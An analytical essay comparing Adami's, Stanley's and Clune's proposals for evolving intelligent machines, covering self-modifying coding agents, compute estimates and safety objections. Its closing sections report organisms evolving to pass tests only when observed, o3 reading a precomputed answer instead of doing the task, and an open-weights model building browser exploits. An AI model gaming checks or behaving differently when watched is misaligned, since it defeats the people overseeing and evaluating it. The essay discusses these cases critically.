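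The first of an AI-GA's three pillars is learned architectures. An outer search proposes a network structure, an inner procedure trains the network, and the outer search uses the result to choose what to try next. This takes a lot of computation, but by 2019 networks found this way had beaten human designs on standard image-recognition tests.

The second pillar is learned learning algorithms. One approach looks for starting weights w from which ordinary gradient descent can quickly learn any of a family of tasks. If one gradient step on task i turns w into wᵢ′ and leaves an error of Eᵢ(wᵢ′), the outer search chooses w to minimize the total error over all the tasks, Σ Eᵢ(wᵢ′). A good w need not perform any task well, as long as it is a short step from weights that do for each task. Another approach trains a recurrent network on many tasks until its internal activity works as a learning procedure,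 so it can learn without changing its weights.

Clune regards the third pillar, generated environments, as the hardest. It resembles a teacher who keeps inventing exercises at the right level. His main example is POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which creates obstacle courses for simulated walking robots:

1. The program trains an agent on an easy course.
2. Once the agent does well enough, the program copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap or raising a tree stump.
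3. It tests the current agents on the new course and discards the course if it is much too hard or too easy.
4. It copies the best performer to the new course, where training continues. The original agent keeps training on the old one.

Agents can also move between courses. In many cases, the agent on a course had stopped improving, and one from another course replaced it and went on to do much better. This is evidence for stepping stones in a system that nobody steered towards a particular final course. But POET could vary only the ruggedness of the ground and the size of the gaps and obstacles, so it could never have produced a different kind of task, such as a chess problem. Clune also admitted that he did not know what reward would make an environment generator keep producing useful challenges, so his proposal moves the difficulty of choosing a fitness function from the agent to the generator.

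An AI-GA does not have to be evolutionary either. Clune is emphatic about this and complains that people keep calling it evolutionary. The outer search could use evolution, gradient descent or other methods. He insists on the point partly because he feared that many machine-learning researchers would dismiss anything labeled evolutionary.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Stanley and Clune have since worked together on *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025), which examines a possible weakness of deep learning by asking whether a network that gives the right answers must also have a good internal organization. It starts from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking one or more parents from a set of 15 images. A version of NEAT then produced the next set. Each picture came from a CPPN that turned the position of a pixel into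 a colour. There was no overall target, but over time users bred butterflies, cars and a skull.

Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network, with an equivalent architecture but random initial weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures were practically identical. Because these networks only draw pictures, the researchers could also display each internal unit's output as an image. The evolved network established the skull's symmetry early and had separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network showed no symmetry until its final layer, and changing its weights only distorted the picture.

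Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. The researchers suspect that large language models have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. This is only suggestive, since a wrong answer does not show how a network is organized, and the researchers acknowledge that such signs fade in larger models.

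The skull comparison does not isolate evolution as the cause either. The evolved network grew gradually as people chose whatever interested them, while the trained network had a fixed structure and a finished picture to copy. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce the same disorder when they pursue a single fixed objective. If so, most of the brains from Adami's laboratory should have it too. But Hintze and Adami credited neuroevolution itself with better-organized networks, even though theirs had a fixed objective. Evolving a network to copy the skull and inspecting it the same way would help show whether the better organization comes from evolution itself or from the lack of a fixed objective.

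*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) weakens the case that evolution is necessary. It repeated Picbreeder with AI models in place of the human visitors. It reports networks that are much less fractured than the trained skull network, but they lack the neat controls for eyes and mouth. The skulls in the two studies also differed from the start, so the comparison is loose.

Stanley is also a co-author of a method that improves gradient descent directly. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network to compress and reconstruct the internal activity of the first. The first network then has to do its task while keeping its activity easy to compress, which favours regular patterns. In outline, it minimizes

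total error = task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how much regularity counts. On division in modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock, in this case at 97), the method cut the median number of training steps a network needed before it could solve unseen problems by a factor of about 12. That count covers the main network's steps and leaves out the work of training the second one. The 2025 paper had hinted that open-ended search might be necessary for well-organized networks. Sheppard and colleagues now think a suitable addition to gradient descent may be enough.

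Better organization could matter for Adami's robots, which would have to learn for years without losing earlier skills. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate the problem with the V-shaped function y = k|x|. If a single weight controls k, training the network on a slightly steeper slope for positive numbers alone also steepens the other half of the V, and returning to the old slope restores both halves. In a badly organized network, the same training disrupts the negative half. Lehman and Stanley found that well-organized networks forgot substantially less, both on this task and on Picbreeder images. The advantage depended on the new material fitting what the network had already learned, and too large a jump in the slope could still break the pattern.

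### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Clune's group has applied the AI-GA idea to large language models. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent analyses its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to make a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

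After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Newer models do far better on SWE-bench, but the underlying model never changed during these rounds, so the gain came from the code around it. The gain also carried over to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19% with the original agent and 59.5% with the evolved one. Progress tapered off when the same unchanged agent made every edit. Removing the archive also hurt progress, because one bad edit then handicapped everything that followed. The best agent's ancestry included two drops in performance, much like EQU's.

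The system's archive and selection are Darwinian, but a language model already trained by gradient descent makes directed changes to the agents. The benchmark and the selection rule were also fixed. This makes the system a partial AI-GA, since it redesigns agents but does not generate their environments.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent edit the procedure that produces its edits, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. That system relied on coding skill to improve both its test scores and its edits, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers does not necessarily get better at rewriting itself. In the median of five runs, a hyperagent's accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 71%, although the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. An earlier hand-built reviewer scored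 63%. The hyperagents also clearly beat the original Darwin Gödel Machine, but their lead over a version that people had customized for each task was not statistically significant. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

Jenny Zhang, who led both projects, told the ALife Newsletter (2026) that the paper on damaged robots first drew her to the field. She turned to self-modification because, in her earlier systems, which invented new tasks for agents to learn, each new task took more attempts than the last, even when difficulty rose by the same amount. Her observation is informal, but it gives some reason to doubt that evolution could reach human-level intelligence in a reasonable time in systems whose way of learning never improves.

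### The three proposals side by side

Adami, Stanley and Clune all contributed to a paper on surprises in digital evolution. But Stanley's essay and Clune's 2019 paper do not discuss Adami's plan for robots, and Adami's commentary deals with one machine. The comparison below is therefore an interpretation of their separate work that none of them has made.

| | Adami | Stanley | Clune |
|---|---|---|---|
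| What the search produces | A robot's controller, including its capacity to learn | Mainly the network's architecture, often with its weights | Architectures, learning algorithms and environments |
| Fixed fitness function? | Yes, in his laboratory's experiments | Often harmful for ambitious goals; select for novelty instead | Scores within each environment, but preferably no fixed final goal |
| Role of gradient descent | None in evolving the brains | Can set the weights of an evolved network | Can run any part of the search |
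| Is a body needed? | Yes, with a long childhood in the physical world | Not part of his argument | A simulated world may be enough; a robot can come later |

Adami and Clune disagree most sharply about the environment. Adami hopes that complicated, social worlds will push robots towards general intelligence. Clune criticizes that kind of plan without naming Adami. He writes that researchers in artificial life have usually built a world by hand and hoped that interactions between its inhabitants would start an evolutionary arms race. He thinks these attempts stalled because the rest of the world stayed the same. Agents competing at virtual football, for example, will not learn to write poetry however long they play. Adami could answer that a rich enough world would not run out of challenges, but somebody would have to build it, and his case against designing brains gives no reason to expect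 that designing such a world would be easier.

Adami and Clune differ less on bodies than the table suggests, since both would begin in simulation. Clune expects a general AI, once it exists, to master a robot quickly, whereas Adami relies on the robot's childhood to produce the general intelligence. The damaged robot supports Adami's point that a body narrows the search, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because the robot learned its map of possible movements with a simulated body before it took a step in the real world.

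## Two objections: deep learning has succeeded, and evolved AI may be unsafe

### Training as a third option

Adami gives engineers a choice between designing a brain and evolving one, but deep learning does neither. People choose a network's architecture, its training data and the error to reduce, and gradient descent then finds the weights. They don't have to understand the brain first, or even the finished network. Hannun (2021) noted in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* that researchers typically don't know why one architecture is more accurate than another.

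By late 2026, training had produced systems with very broad abilities. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They also described an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model with freely available weights, hacked six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks on its own from security patches that had not yet reached users. Biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialized AI tools such as AlphaFold.

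Training has also overcome most of the limits that Palus described in 2015, including trouble with faces and speech. AI remained "special-purpose intelligence" for longer, but a single language model can now review scientific papers and write prose and software.

Trained language models do benefit from evolution, because they learn from text written by people, whose brains evolved. This may explain how engineers could build them without repeating so much of evolution's work, but it is not a reason for engineers to repeat that work.

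### Bodies and self-awareness

Adami's best reply is that he wanted a self-aware machine that has a body and learns about the world by living in it. A typical language model falls well short of that. Its weights stay fixed while people use it, so it can use new information during a task but doesn't develop through years of experience.

Trained models can control bodies, however. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. It is still far from Adami's robot child, because its developers supply most of its knowledge before it starts work. There is no accepted test for self-awareness in either trained models or evolved brains.

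This reply preserves Adami's goal but weakens his explanation of why engineers failed. Engineers still don't understand the brain, yet they have built systems that reason, plan and hold a conversation. Adami would need a separate argument that a body and self-awareness require evolution. His proposal for producing self-awareness, putting robots in a world where they must anticipate one another, could be tested just as well with trained networks.

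### What human evolution proves

Adami, Stanley and Clune all appeal to the fact that evolution has already produced human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identified a problem with this appeal. Anyone who wonders about the origins of intelligence will find that evolution produced their species, whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Because of this observation selection effect, human existence alone may reveal little about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

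How little depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. One of these people discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she were a random pick from everyone who exists. She was certain to be in those rooms after heads, but had only a 1% chance after tails, so

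P(heads) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101

The *self-indication assumption* adds that her existence favours worlds with more people. Before she learns her room number, that makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. This exactly cancels the evidence from the room, so the answer is ½ again.

The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because that view implies far more observers. Shulman and Bostrom admit that such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable. The self-sampling assumption alone does not support the appeal to human existence, so defenders of that appeal need to cite facts that the selection effect does not guarantee.

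One such fact is that cleverness evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants on other branches of the evolutionary tree. But all these animals inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, and no other lineage is known to have reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so.

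The timing also helps. A "hard step" is an evolutionary change so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence needs n hard steps and arises at some point within a habitable period T, the chance that it arises by an earlier time t is roughly

(t / T)ⁿ

People appeared about 4.5 billion years into a period of perhaps 5.6 billion. With seven hard steps, the chance of appearing that early is about one in five. With a hundred, it is less than one in a billion, so Earth's history is strong evidence against a path with hundreds of hard steps.

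Shulman and Bostrom seem right to conclude that selection effects do not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. But what remains of the argument mostly supports the feasibility of AI by any method, including gradient descent. It supports Adami's method in particular only if evolving AI also takes a practical amount of computation.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate every nervous system in evolutionary history. They started with about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time, gave each one 100,000 neurons, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals. That makes 10²⁵ neurons, which a computer would have to simulate for a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. With a very simple model of a neuron, which needs 1,000 operations for each second of activity, the total is

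10²⁵ × 10³ × 3 × 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations

For comparison, OpenAI used nearly 10²⁷ operations to train GPT-6 Astra, according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026). Anthropic has said that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per second | Total operations | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's training |
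|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1,200,000 | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 4 × 10²⁰ |

Shulman and Bostrom gave their result as a speed of between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, sustained for a year. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, since their inputs give about 10³⁴.

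They thought that even a century of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would not close the gap. Training runs have grown much faster than Moore's law, with the research group Epoch AI estimating roughly fivefold growth a year for frontier language models since 2020. At that rate, a training run would match the simple-neuron figure in about 25 years, but few trends that steep last for decades.

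The estimate is probably far higher than the computation an engineer would need, because natural selection did not select specifically for intelligence. Much of evolution produced other things, such as immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom said no one knew whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With simple neurons, simulated evolution would need about 17 orders of magnitude less computation to match GPT-6 Astra's training. A reduction of 10 would leave it infeasible, while 25 would put it far below the computation used for that training.

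The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings, which matters for Adami because he wants complicated, social worlds. Using physical robots for the whole process would mean evolving them in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom calculate that it might then take millions of years to repeat important developments, so Adami is right to do the evolving in simulation.

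Hannun draws a more optimistic lesson from the same history. He argues that researchers devote too little computation to evolution, because it took about a billion times longer than a human childhood. But he acknowledges that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to the best machine learning by 2021. The time and resources evolution took are a weak reason to devote more computation to it, since people don't need to repeat the process.

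### Evolution alongside training

Evolution can still do better than training on some problems. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks could build on earlier skills as tasks got harder. It compared several evolutionary methods with PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, which trains a network's weights by gradient descent to earn more reward. One of the evolutionary methods was Stanley's NEAT, which evolves both weights and wiring.

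In one task, a simple simulated robot had to pass seven points in a maze in the right order. Robots with NEAT networks reached five on average, while those trained with PPO got stuck at the first. In another task, a network had to determine whether the number of 1s in a string was odd, as the strings grew from two bits to six. PPO solved only the two-bit level. When the researchers started with the six-bit problem instead, PPO solved it perfectly and NEAT did slightly worse. PPO could evidently learn the six-bit problem but had trouble moving from one level to the next.

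That is encouraging for Adami, whose robots would have to build on old skills for years. But when the researchers replaced the simple robot in the maze with a four-legged one, NEAT also got only as far as the first point. It lost its advantage with the more complicated body, which is the kind Adami has in mind. The researchers did not test forms of reinforcement learning designed for this kind of transfer, so trained networks might also do better than they did here.

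Other projects use evolution to improve systems that gradient descent has already trained. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, took language models with billions of weights and evolved all the weights further. Their method makes N copies of a model, adds a different random change εᵢ to each copy's weights, and gives each copy a score Rᵢ. It then combines the changes, giving more influence to those that scored well:

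w(new) = w + α · (1/N) · Σ Rᵢ εᵢ

Here α sets the size of the step. With only 30 copies of the model at a time, the method beat standard reinforcement learning on a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic. This was surprising because randomly changing billions of weights had seemed far too inefficient a way to search. But the models had already learned language through gradient descent, so the experiment does not show that evolution could have produced them from scratch.

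AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs while the weights of its language models stay fixed. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. It also found faster code for training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses, which cut the training time by 1%. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a trained model's informed guesses replace random mutations.

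These hybrids reverse the order Adami proposes. He wants evolution to produce a brain that can then learn, whereas Qiu's team and Google DeepMind start with a system that has already learned and use evolution to improve it or its output. The hybrids are good evidence that evolution is useful as a tool, but they don't support his idea that it should come first.

### Adami's safety argument

Adami argues that evolved robots are safe mainly because they develop slowly. In the abstract of his 2015 talk, he wrote that they "do not present a threat to humans" because their brains develop at the same speed as people's and they start out as naive as infants. He told Palus that robots might become adept and clever but never more intelligent than humans, because "We are going to be their teachers".

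We can't infer much about an infant's instincts from its ignorance. Adami expects his robots to have instincts from the start, and these would depend on what evolution had selected for. A newborn robot might be harmless only because it was still weak and clumsy.

Also, only the first robot would need the slow childhood. According to *Evolving robot brains*, Adami's group already downloads evolved brains into robots. An educated brain is data, so its owner could copy it into a thousand bodies without educating each one. Part of the education could happen in simulation, which often runs much faster than real time. At 100 times normal speed, a 15-year childhood would take about 55 days. Adami could answer that robots must learn from real objects and people, which can't be sped up. That might slow the first robot's education, but its owner could still copy its brain afterward.

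Having human teachers does not limit how capable a robot can become, either. Pupils often surpass their teachers, and the Go program that beat a top player in 2016 played far better than the people who built it. Nothing else in Adami's argument implies a limit on how capable an evolved brain could become.

In the same article by Palus, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a different concern, that independent robots would choose morally bad ways of carrying out their tasks. He said a machine told only to make paper clips or calculate digits of pi would look for the optimal way to do it, which might mean turning the whole planet into computing facilities. The example is extreme, but a slow childhood doesn't resolve this concern, because the danger depends on what the machine eventually pursues and how capable it becomes. Good teaching might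 give a robot better aims, or it might only make the robot better at pursuing the aims it already has.

### Meeting the score and missing the point

Adami co-authored a paper that gives many reasons for caution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which evolution satisfied a fitness function without doing what the researchers wanted. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across the ground, scoring them on their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and earned high scores by falling over. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

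Another case bears more directly on safety. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then replication rates began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. When Ofria made the test inputs match those in the normal environment, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some could pass the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each family line and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

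Selection favoured whatever got these organisms past the test, without their intending to deceive anyone. The same thing could happen if people relied on a robot's long childhood to reveal its faults. If they rejected every robot that misbehaved under observation and bred from the rest, they could end up with robots that misbehaved only when nobody was watching.

Trained systems have the same weakness. Clune told Software Engineering Daily (2018) that optimization in general produces this kind of surprise, not just evolution. In the 2025 comparison by Nisioti and colleagues, a simulated running robot trained with PPO learned to charge at obstacles without adjusting to them, and often flipped over. On a harder course, evolved robots got past the obstacles, but mainly by flipping over too. METR, which tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's large language model o3, when asked to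 make a program faster, had instead looked up the answer that the scoring program had already calculated. So badly chosen scores are no reason to prefer training to evolution, but they do undermine Adami's assurance that people have nothing to fear.

### Clune's warnings

Clune also argued for a process that creates intelligence automatically, but he took the dangers more seriously than Adami did. In his 2019 paper he called research on AI-generating algorithms more dangerous than building AI by hand, partly because progress might come suddenly. He expected to see signs beforehand, but thought someone might put the right ingredients together without realizing it until afterwards. In Adami's picture, by contrast, people have at least a decade to get used to each new mind.

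Clune also warned that people would have less control over the values of such an AI. Researchers might try to speed up progress by making simulated creatures compete as fiercely as animals do, and the winners might then be violent, jealous or deceptive because those traits had helped them survive. The same warning applies to Adami's plan to evolve robots in social worlds. Whether these worlds reward cooperation or treachery depends on their rules, and Adami did not explain in his public statements from 2015 how he would choose them. Clune added that the resulting minds might be very hard to understand, though he pointed out that ordinary neural networks already are. He still favoured going ahead, with safety research designed for these systems, partly because he thought society would pursue the fastest route to AI anyway and should know the risks.

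Clune's last concern was for the simulated creatures. Animals suffered enormously during the evolution of human intelligence, and he asked whether it would be ethical to repeat that in a computer. A single run of the block-catching experiment tested about a million brains, and there is little reason to think that networks of 16 nodes felt anything. But Adami wants to evolve brains that do feel, and the same procedure would then discard sentient beings in very large numbers. In his 2023 column, Adami at least treats the dangers and ethics of creating sentient machines as open questions, which is more defensible than the confidence of his 2015 statements.
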